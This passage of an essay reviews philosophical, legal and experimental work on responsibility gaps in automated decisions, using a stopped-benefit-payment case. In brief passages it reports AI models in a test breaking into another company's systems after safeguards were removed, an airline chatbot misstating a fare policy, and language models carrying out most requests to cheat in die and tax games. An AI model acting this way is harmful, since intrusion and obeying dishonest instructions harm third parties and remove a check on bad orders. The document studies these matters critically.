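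To support this, Kiener borrows the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when people fail to do what they had reason to do, they still have reason to do the next best thing. A father who fails to take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Kiener holds that when precautions fail, answering to the victims is part of the next best thing. He offers this as the best explanation of what we expect of the driver, not as a proof. David Shoemaker disagrees. The driver has no reason to endorse hitting pedestrians and nothing in his conduct to correct, so the accident does not reflect his judgement. For Shoemaker, that means the driver is not answerable for it.

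With AI, many people can meet Kiener's condition at the same time. He imagines Carol, who writes software that speeds a car up when its sensors report a clear road. The software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. The crash would not have happened without both the software and the tyres. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash. He says answerability does not come in degrees, though someone who contributed more may have a stronger duty to reply, and it may be right to ask that person first.

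His condition leaves some people out. Suppose Dan's settings make the car speed up, and Carol's backup system would have done so if they had not. Her system played no part in the crash, so she is not answerable for it. But engineers, testers, regulators, designers and users all have duties to guard against crashes, and many of them will have contributed to an ordinary accident. Kiener therefore thinks AI leaves us with an abundance of responsibility. This is a problem because no victim can question everyone, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

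For the claimant, this resembles the problem of many hands. She is somewhat better off, though, because she does not have to prove that anyone was at fault, and nobody involved can refuse to answer by blaming the others.

Kiener's argument is weak in what it accepts as an answer. For Kiener, a driver whom everyone knows to be blameless need only say that he did his best and that what went wrong was beyond his control. This is enough after an accident. Nobody decided that the lorry should hit the child, so a driver who describes his precautions leaves nothing out. But the agency presents a stopped payment as a decision, and decisions are supposed to have grounds. An official who says "we tested the software with great care, and we are sorry" has not given the grounds for stopping the payment.

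A further difficulty is that the claimant cannot know whether Kiener's condition covers her case until somebody tells her why her payment stopped. The condition applies to harm that people had an obligation to guard against, and the agency had no obligation to guard against stopping payments correctly. Kiener could reply that his condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that she may be owed an answer on other grounds. That is surely right, but then his condition alone does not establish her right to ask.

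### Taking answerability by declaration

Some philosophers think that if nobody is responsible for what a system does, somebody can volunteer to be. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a senior commander should, as a condition of her post, accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever her autonomous weapons do. They compare her to a patient who takes on some of the risk of an operation by consenting to it.

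Kiener rejects the proposal because blame requires fault. A commander who was at fault deserves blame whether or not she signed anything, and signing cannot make a faultless commander deserve it, just as nobody comes to deserve hatred by declaring that he does. Criminal law punishes some people without proof of fault, but mostly for minor offences that carry little stigma, unlike killing civilians. Making the arrangement voluntary would be fairer to the commander, but the gap would remain whenever she refused.

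Kiener proposes that people can take on answerability, which is a lighter burden than punishment. He and David Enoch both hold that a person can make herself responsible by declaring that she is. In Kiener's version, she can do this before or after the harm, and she takes on an obligation to explain herself to the victims, along with further duties such as apologising and trying to prevent a repetition.

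Kiener compares this to promising. On David Owens's account, promises bind us partly because people have an interest in controlling what others owe them. Kiener thinks someone who has suffered harm has a similar interest. She wants somebody to owe her an explanation, not just to give her one, and she wants to decide whether to insist on it. Only people involved in developing or using the system can satisfy this interest. A stranger who volunteered might insult her. If the harm is severe and nobody else can meaningfully come forward, Kiener thinks a suitably placed person may be obliged to.

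Kiener takes most seriously the objection that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it. His later theory of the lorry driver lets him reply that many people were answerable all along, and that the one who steps forward permits the victim to turn to her without treating her unfairly. This makes the proposal easier to believe but also more modest, because the declaration no longer fills a gap and mainly settles who will speak for the people who already owed an answer.

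Another objection is that the declaration is redundant, because if a victim's need for an explanation is great enough, whoever can easily provide one ought to do so anyway. Kiener replies that a duty to help people in need is usually too vague for the victim to claim it from anyone in particular, and that nobody can properly apologise for something she was not responsible for. He has less to say to the complaint that people may keep quiet. He admits that the gap may narrow rather than close, and suggests that organisations could make taking answerability a condition of certain jobs. The benefit agency could do this now by appointing an official whose contract requires her to answer for every payment the software stops.

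### What the law has done

Courts and legislators have assigned responsibility for automated systems even though philosophers still disagree about who bears it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards. Another page on the airline's website ruled this out, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference. He took the matter to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and the airline argued that it was not liable for information the chatbot had provided. The tribunal member took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and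 ordered it to compensate the passenger for negligent misrepresentation.

The ruling does not bind other courts, but it shows that a tribunal can reach this result without any theory of AI. The member treated the chatbot as part of the website and asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot's information was accurate. He decided the case without finding out why the chatbot had got the policy wrong, and Air Canada gave him no information about the nature of the chatbot.

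California has taken the same position by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute that the system caused the harm, present evidence that nobody could have foreseen it, or argue that someone else was at fault. Defendants in California can therefore still raise Matthias's point about knowledge as an argument about foreseeability. The statute itself also doesn't require a defendant who loses to explain anything. A lawsuit may bring out documents and testimony that explain what happened, if the victim can afford to sue and an explanation exists.

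*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* questions whether making the company responsible is enough when the problem is something a chatbot said. Anyone who makes a statement or a promise takes on a commitment to the person addressed. If a clerk tells a passenger that he can claim the reduction later, the passenger may ask her how she knows. The paper argues that this commitment is missing when a chatbot produces the words, and that treating the chatbot as someone's proxy does not supply it.

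The Air Canada ruling is only an apparent counterexample. The tribunal made the airline pay for what its chatbot said, but nobody there had to defend the statement as something they had reason to believe, and the airline's actual policy was the opposite.

### Whether people are any less opaque

Several writers doubt the assumption behind all this, that the claimant would have got something better from a human official. John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people often hold machines to a higher standard than they hold one another. When a judge or an official explains a decision, she describes her beliefs, her aims and the considerations she thought relevant, and nobody asks what her neurons were doing. Someone who demands to see the inner workings of a neural network is asking for a kind of explanation that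 no official has given. They think it would be fairer to ask both officials and machines for the kind of practical reasons that people already give one another.

Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, similarly argues that a hospital should care more about whether careful tests have shown a diagnostic system to be accurate and reliable for its task than about whether anyone can explain its outputs. He compares such systems to aspirin, which doctors rightly prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did.

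Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that, with the right rules and records, algorithms can be easier to examine than people. A manager who rejects a woman's application may hide his motive or be unaware of it. If software rejected her, an investigator with access to it can see what it was designed to predict and which data its designers used, and can run the same application again with one detail changed. The investigator can't repeat the manager's decision in this way, because he would remember the first application and know he was being watched.

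Kroll's example of such an examination is ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether people under arrest will offend again. The audit found that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll notes that this disparity follows mathematically from different arrest rates and a requirement that scores mean the same for everyone, but the audit still revealed a question of fairness that nobody had noticed. A single judge hears far fewer cases, so her errors would be much harder to measure.

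The argument from human opacity works well against anyone who insists on following every calculation a system makes. It also weakens nostalgia for the human caseworker, who might have rejected a claim because she disliked the claimant's accent and written "insufficient evidence" on the form. Haidt's work on rationalisation suggests that she might have believed the evidence was insufficient.

The argument works less well against the claimant's own demand. She asked on what grounds the agency had stopped her payment, not how the software worked, and those grounds are the practical kind of reason that Zerilli and colleagues think people should give. A caseworker who writes "earnings over the limit" may be hiding her real motive, but she has committed herself to a ground that the claimant can check against a payslip, and a tribunal can overturn the decision if the ground is false. Nobody is committed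 to a list of factors until an official adopts it, and demanding that an official do so applies the old standard to the new system.

The comparison with aspirin has a similar limit. A patient who takes aspirin can tell whether her pain has gone, and she can refuse the drug, whereas the claimant can't refuse the software. Whether the agency was right to stop the claimant's payment depends partly on the law and partly on what counts as a good reason for withholding rent money. An accuracy rate can't settle that, because someone has to decide which stops count as correct before the rate can be calculated.

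Rerunning her claim with the old address would give her better evidence of what made the difference than a caseworker could have. But the investigator would still need access to the model, and the agency would still have to explain why moving house should matter. Kleinberg and colleagues are mainly concerned with detecting discrimination, and knowing that a detail made a difference may be enough for that.

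### Gaps worth having

Danaher points out that nearly everyone in the debate assumes responsibility gaps are bad. He argues that some are welcome because of what he calls tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict so that no decision can satisfy them all and any choice leaves a moral stain on the person who makes it.

In one of Danaher's examples, a doctor has two patients, aged eighty and fifty, and the time and resources to save only one. Some philosophers say she faces no real dilemma, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Others say she can resolve it by working out which choice would save more years of healthy life. Following Williams and the philosopher Lisa Tessman, Danaher finds both replies hollow. The doctor may accept the calculation and still be unable to stop thinking about the patient she let die.

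Danaher describes several ways people cope with tragic choices. They may persuade themselves that the choice was not tragic, which he calls illusionism. They may delegate it, or they may make it themselves and bear the psychological consequences. All of these have drawbacks. If the doctor delegates the choice to a colleague, for instance, the colleague has to live with it. Handing the choice to a machine may spare everyone, since the machine would not suffer over it, but only if nobody then insists on finding a human to carry the burden. This is why Danaher thinks we should sometimes leave the gap open.

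He claims only that delegating to machines is sometimes virtuous, and he accepts that some designs make tragic choices more burdensome. An engineer, for instance, might have to decide in advance, calmly and in writing, whom a car should hit in an unavoidable crash, whereas a driver would have made that choice in a panic.

The stopped payment is not a tragic choice, because the agency could have met both its duty to pay people who qualify and its duty to prevent fraud by telephoning the claimant before it stopped her money. Decisions to refuse loans, jobs and benefits may be hard to get right, but they do not usually force anyone to wrong one person to save another. Danaher's argument therefore covers only a small part of what organisations automate.

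Even in the case of the two patients, he is thinking mainly of the person who has to choose. The dead patient's family might not want a doctor to suffer, but they might want to hear that there was one ventilator, that the hospital gives priority to patients with the best chance of surviving, and why it thinks this is right. A hospital official can tell them this without anyone bearing guilt for the death. So a society could welcome the gap in blame and still insist that somebody answer for the rule. If the hospital used an opaque model that had learned its own priorities, the doctor would be spared guilt, but the family would lose this explanation as well as someone to blame.

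Da Silva offers a way to tell which gaps to fill. He would fill a gap when several conditions hold together:

- it threatens more than trivial harm;
- it is unavoidable, or there are reasons to let it arise;
- someone can do something about the harm;
- doing so would achieve a good that responsibility exists to serve;
- there are reasons to call on a particular person;
- nothing else would achieve that good.

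Punishing the doctor would fail this test, because punishing someone who could not have saved both patients would serve no good of that kind. The stopped payment passes because losing one's rent money is serious, the agency may have good reasons to automate, it can repay and explain, and its director is an obvious person to call on. If the good in question is that the claimant should know why the agency stopped her payment, only an explanation from the agency will achieve it, since an insurance fund could do no more than replace her money.

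### Paying without knowing why

This points to a difficulty for everyone who denies that there is a gap worth fearing. A person can pay, apologise or accept the blame and still have no reasons to give. Danaher cites a report for the European Commission on autonomous vehicles that distinguishes three gaps. After a crash, there may be nobody to give a public account of the harm, nobody to blame, or nobody to pay damages, and closing one of these gaps does not close the others. Air Canada paid damages, but the passenger never learned what had gone wrong. A commander who accepts responsibility in advance for whatever her weapons do does not thereby learn why one of them fired. If the agency's director declares, as Kiener proposes, that she will answer for every stopped payment, the claimants will know whom to write to, but she may be promising answers that nobody at the agency can give.

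A year after denying that there is a gap, Tigard concedes in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021) that users and even designers will often not know why a system reached a decision. He calls the demand for reasons "often, by and large, a forlorn endeavor". This is consistent with his earlier paper, because a person can be responsible for something she can't explain. But if both papers are right, a claimant probably won't get an answer even though someone is responsible.

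The argument from human opacity does not remove this difficulty either, because a human decision-maker must at least find a reason she is willing to put her name to, while an official who signs whatever the software produces need not. *Find the Gap* adds that the people inside automated systems rarely have roles that make them answerable to the people the systems harm. At the benefit agency, the lawyer who settles a claimant's complaint may not know about the threshold, and the manager who set it may never hear from her.

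Defenders of the legal approach have a good reply, which is that an agency that has to pay compensation whenever it stops someone's payments and cannot explain why will soon want explanations. It may then keep better records or buy a simpler system. Whether it does so depends on how much the unexplained stops cost it. If three stops in a hundred are wrong, and only a few of the people affected ever complain, compensating those few promptly may be cheaper than finding out why the software stopped their payments.

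## The case that organisations create the gap because it serves them

When explaining a decision costs more than paying compensation for it, the benefit agency has a reason to stay ignorant. Some writers suspect that the people who run automated systems could usually answer for them, or could have put themselves in a position to, but arrange things so that they don't have to.

### Accountability sinks

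Dan Davies, who used to analyse investment banks, introduced the term "accountability sink" in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) for an arrangement that absorbs blame so that no identifiable person has to answer for a decision. A rule book can do this as well as a computer. Either one breaks the connection between the person who suffers from a decision and the people who could change it.

At the benefit agency, the official who takes the claimant's call can see that her payment has stopped but can't restart it. He can truthfully say that stopping it wasn't his decision. The manager who set the threshold could restart it, but her number is not on the letter, so only the official hears the claimant's anger.

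Davies draws on cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, so he worries as much about what the organisation fails to learn as about unfairness to the caller. The economist J. Bradford DeLong, reviewing the book for Project Syndicate, describes a sink as a place where things are clearly going wrong but the system can neither detect nor correct the problem. If complaints never reach the manager, she will judge the threshold by payments stopped and money saved, so a wrongful stop will look like a success.

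An accountability sink protects managers from awkward questions, but it also stops the organisation from finding out about its own mistakes. This complicates the claim that sinks serve organisations, because an organisation may well be worse off under an arrangement that suits everyone who runs it.

### The operator who takes the blame

Sometimes an organisation blames the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator may bear the moral and legal responsibility although she had little control over the failure, which protects the technology rather than the human.

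One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly showed the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. A clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks before the accident, but managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed it mainly to human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but it too wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

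Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to work out what was happening. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

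Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. Under the American standard, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. But research has found that pilots' skills fade and their attention drops when automation does most of the flying, so they are likely to handle a sudden emergency badly. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have failed.

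The benefit agency could produce the same result by requiring a caseworker to approve every stop, while giving her only a minute for each case and showing her only the score. When a stop turns out to be wrong, the agency can name her as the person who approved it, and the claimant can question her. She can explain what she saw and why she approved the stop, but not why the score was high or why she had only a minute.

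Operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the machine, not the technicians. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. She infers that operators are most likely to be blamed straight after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate.

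Two famous accidents cannot show how common this is. Elish also says that operators may absorb blame "accidentally or intentionally", and that her concept does not explain why accountability gaps occur. Her cases show who benefits when the operator takes the blame, but not that anyone planned it.

### Agency laundering

Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, come closer to describing deliberate evasion. A money launderer mixes illegal cash with an honest business's takings so that nobody asks where it came from. They think people can similarly hide their responsibility for a decision by mixing their own part in it with a process.

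They imagine the chair of a university department who wants to abolish a subject. She has the authority to do it herself, but she wants to avoid a row with the people who teach it. She therefore appoints a committee of colleagues she knows will vote to abolish it, and when the teachers complain, she tells them the committee decided. In a second version, opinion in the department is so one-sided that any committee would abolish the subject. The chair knows this, but she appoints one because she believes in departmental democracy. The committee votes for abolition in both versions, but only the first chair is hiding something. Her colleagues can ask why she set up a committee, but they do not know to ask why she chose those members.

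Rubel and his co-authors define agency laundering by five conditions, all of which must hold:

- a person or organisation is morally responsible for some area;
- it ensures that something else, such as a committee or an algorithm, partly causes what happens there;
- it credits that thing with qualities such as neutrality or reliability;
- this obscures how far the person or organisation caused the outcome;
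- as a result, it fails to account adequately for events in that area.

The conditions distinguish between two methods the taxi company Uber has used to keep drivers working. Its app reminds drivers how close they are to their earnings goal for the shift. This may be manipulative, but Rubel and colleagues do not count it as laundering, because Uber has said openly what it is doing and why. The app also tells drivers when to expect "surge" prices, as though it were forecasting the weather. Travis Kalanick, who then ran the company, said the market set the price. But Uber decides what a surge is and uses the prospect of one to bring drivers out, so Rubel and colleagues count this as laundering.

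Their account fits the stopped payment well because it builds on Angela Smith's view of answerability. Suppose the agency's director had ordered a threshold that would save twelve million a year, and then told parliament that an objective system identifies doubtful claims. She would know why so many payments stop, but her talk of objectivity would keep people from asking her.

It is less clear whether laundering has to be deliberate. Intention is not among the five conditions, yet the two chairs differ mainly in what they intend. Rubel and colleagues also apply the term to Facebook, whose automated advertising system offered advertisers antisemitic categories of user in 2017. Facebook's chief operating officer said that the company had never intended or anticipated this. Rubel and colleagues reply that Facebook laundered its agency even if it was merely negligent, because pointing to the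 automated process did not account for its decision to run that process with so little supervision. They are right that Facebook's explanation was inadequate. But it is odd to say that someone can launder agency without knowing it, and if the term covers such cases, we can't infer anything about motive from finding one.

### Neutral machines and rogue machines

In *Artificial Intelligence and Rationalized Unaccountability*, the organisation scholars Mikko Vesa and Janne Tienari extend the charge from particular managers to a way of thinking, and ask whether AI has become an ideology of elites. The phrase "rationalized unaccountability" suggests that those in charge escape questions because their decisions appear rational. If people accept that software is more objective than any caseworker, asking the director to justify a stop may look like asking her to interfere with an impartial process.

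An ideology is hard to test for, and the director may sincerely believe that a score treats claimants more fairly than a caseworker would. Sometimes she may even be right. But the belief would relieve her of questions whether or not it was true, which gives her a reason not to examine it too closely. (Whether this amounts to a concentration of power is a separate matter.)

People can also avoid questions by describing a machine as out of control. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and several newspapers reported that the models had gone rogue. *The System From Nowhere* (Salvaggio, 2026) objects that this description leaves out the decisions that made the break-in possible. OpenAI had trained a model to be good at coding and cybersecurity, removed the safeguards that would have blocked an attack, and tested it on a machine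 with a live network connection. Salvaggio thinks the word "rogue" makes what looks like incompetence sound more like science fiction. He wants reporters to start by asking which human decisions led the model to behave as it did.

All three headlines that Salvaggio quotes name OpenAI, so readers could tell whose models they were. But the word obscures the fact that OpenAI's staff had choices, and that someone could ask them to justify removing the safeguards, which they could do without understanding the model. Hugging Face might also want to know why the models attacked it rather than another company, and a full account of the test conditions might not explain that. Salvaggio is persuasive that the question about the staff's choices should come first, but less so if he means that it is the only one worth asking.

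### Passing a choice to another person

All these mechanisms assume that passing a decision on protects the person who does so. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested this with 920 students in Zurich, who played for money in groups of four. One student, the allocator, could divide twenty points equally, or take nine for himself and nine for a partner and leave one each for two recipients. In most versions of the game he could instead pass the choice to his partner, who could not refuse. In one version he could pass it to a computerised die, which everyone knew had a 40 per cent chance of producing the unfair split. One of the recipients could then give up a point to deduct up to seven from the other players.

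The recipients' decisions show whom they held responsible for an unfair split:

| Version of the game | Who or what made the unfair split | Average points taken from the allocator | Average points taken from the partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allocator may pass the choice to his partner | The allocator | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Allocator may pass the choice to his partner | The partner | 1.31 | 3.96 |
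| Allocator must split equally or pass the choice to his partner | The partner | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| Allocator may pass the choice to a die | The allocator | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| Allocator may pass the choice to a die | The die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Passing the choice to the partner removed more than two-thirds of the allocator's punishment, even though recipients knew exactly what he had done. It worked almost as well when passing the choice on was his only way to get the unfair split. Allocators took advantage of this, with 56 per cent passing the choice on when recipients could punish, compared with 17 per cent when they could not. In a ten-round version, recipients never learned to blame the allocator more, and allocators passed the choice on more often as the game continued.

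The die is the closest thing in the experiment to an automated system. It protected the allocator less than a partner did, but it still reduced his punishment by more than a third, and hardly any of the punishment he avoided fell on the partner. Some of the blame therefore disappeared, which is roughly what Davies means by a sink, whereas most of it moved to the partner when the partner made the choice. The comparison is imperfect because nobody designs a die to prefer one outcome, but somebody at the benefit agency chose the software and its threshold.

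The partner had a free choice, unlike Elish's operators. A spokesperson is more like them. Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting Blame* describes a similar game in which a spokesperson sometimes announced the allocator's decision. Recipients punished the spokesperson as well as the allocator. An official who reads out the software's decisions over the telephone might be blamed in the same way.

### Passing a task to a machine

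Delegating a task to a machine may also change what people are willing to allow. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, report thirteen experiments, most based on a game in which participants see ten rolls of a die and earn a cent for every point they report. They can cheat by reporting higher numbers than they saw.

In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. About 95 per cent of those who reported for themselves were honest. Of those who wrote an explicit rule for the program, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6", about 75 per cent asked for honest reports. Of those who chose examples for the program to learn from, about half were honest. When people only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent were honest. A second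 study with 801 people, who could choose whether to use the program, gave almost the same results.

The figure for the dial counts as honest only those who chose the accuracy end of its seven settings, so somebody who turned it one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. Köbis and colleagues say their findings also hold when they compare the numbers people reported, so the scoring cannot account for the whole effect. They think people cheat more when they can get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it. Similarly, a minister who asks a software firm to "maximise recovered funds" never has to say that people who move house should lose their rent money. If the software learns to stop their payments, he can truthfully say he didn't ask for that.

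Using a machine does not in itself seem to tempt people to cheat. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, there was no clear sign that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked other people. In a later experiment on declaring income for tax, the difference was only about two percentage points.

Human and machine agents differed much more in whether they obeyed the instructions. Human agents carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating, although they would have earned more by complying. Four language models carried out about 95 per cent of such requests in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. But the result suggests that an organisation loses a check on bad instructions when it automates. A caseworker told to stop a payment on bad grounds may refuse,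 or at least ask why, and her manager then has to come up with a reason.

### From the laboratory to the agency

These games show that people can escape blame by passing a decision on, and that many will do so for that purpose alone. They cannot show how often institutions delegate to escape blame. Bartling and Fischbacher deliberately removed every ordinary reason for delegating, such as lack of time or expertise, whereas an agency that buys software usually has several of these reasons. The stakes were also small, and most participants played only one round with strangers, while a director has a career to protect and has to reckon with auditors, journalists and courts.

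Some of these differences suggest that the games underestimate the problem. The recipients in Zurich knew who had passed the choice on, but the claimant does not know who chose the software or set the threshold. Other differences suggest that the games overestimate it. Recipients could take points from the allocator but could not question him, so the experiment measured blame, not answerability. A tribunal that can summon the director and question her about the threshold might hold her more responsible than the recipients held the allocator.

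Some evidence of the motive comes from outside the laboratory. Bartling and Fischbacher quote a consulting firm that offered troubled companies a temporary executive to make the unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leadership could start with a clean reputation. A firm would be unlikely to advertise this service if nobody wanted it, but this is only one advertisement, and it concerns people rather than software.

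### When nobody meant it

One objection is that the gap could arise without anyone planning it. Perhaps the agency cut its telephone staff one year to save money and bought the software the next, and a privacy rule then barred the remaining staff from opening tax records. Each step would have had a decent reason, but together they would have left nobody able to tell a claimant why her payment had stopped.

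Davies's own account readily allows for this. As DeLong reports it, when a sink forms, the whole system is at fault and there is no one to blame. Davies also regards delegation as essential, because no one can run a large organisation without handing most decisions to rules, subordinates or devices. People install thermostats, for example, to save themselves from watching the temperature, rather than to avoid blame.

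The objection refutes the claim that organisations generally set up sinks on purpose, but it is weaker against the claim that sinks last because they are convenient. Once claimants, journalists or a tribunal have told the director that nobody can explain the stops, keeping the arrangement is a decision, and people can ask her to justify it. She may have a good reason, such as the cost of hiring more caseworkers, but she can no longer say that the arrangement just happened.

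One way to look for a self-interested motive is to compare the mistakes an organisation can explain with those it can't. If the technology alone were to blame, a benefits agency should find it about as hard to explain why its software wrongly let a payment through as why it wrongly stopped one. If the agency can trace the first kind of mistake, which costs it money, within a week, but never traces the second, which costs claimants money, then the software's opacity does not fully explain the gap. Even this would not prove bad faith, because staff tend to keep the records they expect someone to ask for, and auditors may ask about overpayments every year while nobody with authority asks about wrongful stops.

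## Whether only humans can answer to one another

Even if the benefit agency kept good records of its wrongful stops and its software could tell each claimant exactly why her payment had stopped, some philosophers would deny that the software had answered her. In their view, people owe one another answers because they can hurt each other, and because facing the person they have hurt can shame them and change what they do next. The claimant can get information from the software, but she cannot make it feel shame or remorse.

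### Knowledge and control as a "red herring"

The Edinburgh philosophers Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant make a detailed case for this view in *Find the Gap*. They first reject Matthias's emphasis on knowledge and control, calling these conditions a "red herring" because people often lack full knowledge of their own conduct and full control over it. Hunger, tiredness and unconscious bias affect our decisions without our noticing, and when asked for our reasons, we may invent some and believe them.

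If that were enough to remove responsibility, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything. Yet we go on holding one another responsible, so Vallor and Vierkant look for something else that justifies the practice. They find it in the work of Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who think that holding people responsible helps them become better at acting responsibly. Much of this improvement comes from resentment and shame. A man who sees how much he hurt a friend by forgetting her birthday may remember it next year, even if he never finds out why he forgot. Vallor and Vierkant compare being responsible to mountain biking, because both are skills people have to keep up.

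Holding someone answerable works only if other people's feelings can affect them. Vallor and Vierkant imagine a doctor whose wrong diagnosis leaves a patient permanently disabled. She cannot say why she read his symptoms as she did, but they both know that she is the one who must answer for the mistake. His distress may lead her to check her guesses with a colleague in future.

Suppose an automated system makes the same mistake, and the only medical professional involved checks samples of its results from time to time. She belongs to a team of engineers and data scientists, none of whom has met the patient, and it is unclear why she should be the one to face him. Vallor and Vierkant then change the story again. This time, the medic invented and built the system and is its only user. She may be just as unable to explain the diagnosis, but she clearly must answer for it. They conclude that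 the team had no one whom the patient had trusted and whom his response could affect, and they call this the vulnerability gap.

Software contributes to the gap because it feels nothing. The people who run it have feelings, but their organisations usually keep them away from anyone it harms. Vallor and Vierkant's example is an airline desk agent facing a stranded passenger. Ten years ago she could have telephoned the operations staff and argued on his behalf. Now an automated system decides how to rebook him, and she can only read out the result. His anger may still upset her, but they both know she does not deserve it, and it will not improve anything the airline does.

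Vallor and Vierkant accept that corporations and bureaucracies had this problem long before AI, and they expect the remedies to be similar. They think AI makes it worse by breaking up acts that used to express one person's purposes. For instance, they say that an artist who would blush if caught copying a colleague's work feels much less shame when an image generator has done the copying. They base this on online conversations they have seen, which is weak evidence.

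Some of the psychology is shaky too. In one of the experiments they cite, national flags shown without people noticing moved voters towards the political centre, but they concede that researchers dispute whether such results can be reproduced. The argument does not depend on these experiments, because cases like the doctor's are familiar enough. But the patient whose medic built her own system is no better off than the applicant whom the landlady's model turned down. The patient knows whom to ask but still will not learn why the system misread his results.

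Vallor and Vierkant would say that an answer need not be an explanation. Following the legal philosopher Antony Duff, they also count apologies, remedies and reforms as answers, and they point out that a victim may care more about these. That is plausible for the patient, since no explanation will cure him. But the woman whose payment has stopped still needs to be told the grounds, so in her case it matters what the officials know.

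It is also unclear what kind of vulnerability the argument requires. An official who has handled benefit claims for thirty years and no longer feels anything when claimants cry still owes them answers. If only feelings count, it is hard to explain why he does. Vallor and Vierkant could say that he is vulnerable in other ways. Their doctor risks her reputation, income and professional status as well as her peace of mind. But a company can also lose its reputation, money and licence, so if such losses are enough, some things that are not human can answer.

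### The Pope and the computer scientist

A religious version of the claim need not depend on feelings. Catholic teaching traces responsibility to the reason, free will and conscience that God gave human beings, and a machine that acted ashamed would still have none of these. Vallor and Vierkant rule out moral agency only for today's systems. A future machine that could really suffer might be vulnerable in the way they require.

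Pope Leo XIV has written an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, on AI. *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (Holy See Press Office, 2026) gives the encyclical's theme as "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". The Pope signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. The choice of date suggests that he sees AI, like factory labour, as something to judge by what it does to people. Anyone who does not share the Church's beliefs about the soul will need another reason to think that a machine could never be answerable.

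Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for early work on virtual reality, offers a secular one. *Goertzel & Lanier clash over AI autonomy & control* (Salmon, 2026) reports that he debated accountability in January 2026 with Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI company SingularityNET. TechRadar's *Society cannot function if no one is accountable for AI* quotes Lanier as saying that, however autonomous an AI system is, "some human has to be responsible for what it does". He argues that law and society depend on people being real, and that assigning responsibility to technology would "undo civilization".

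Lanier is describing how we ought to assign responsibility, and he may well be right. But making a human responsible does not give that human anything to tell the claimant. On his wider view of AI, which Boran (2026) sums up in the title *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, there are so many people behind any system that it is hard to choose who should answer for it. The law also already holds companies responsible, although a company is not a person in Lanier's sense.

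### Companies that give reasons

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Christian List (2021), uses companies as a model for thinking about machines. List counts something as an agent if it represents how things are, has goals, and acts on both. Economists and political scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents of this kind, and List takes this as good reason to think they are. He discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the company sloppy at every level, yet nobody bore as much legal responsibility as seemed right. List suggests that holding the company itself responsible might have avoided this gap in responsibility.

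List thinks an agent is fit to be held responsible only if it can judge its choices right or wrong, act on those judgements, has the information to make them, and has control over what it chooses. Something is not responsible merely because it would be convenient if it were. A hurricane may do enormous damage for which no human is to blame, but that does not make the hurricane responsible. A well-organised company meets List's conditions through procedures and bodies such as compliance departments and ethics committees. People can challenge the company with reasons and get reasons back, which is what Philip Pettit means by calling an organisation "conversable". List sees nothing in principle to stop software from meeting the same conditions, though he did not claim in 2021 that any existing system was truly conversable.

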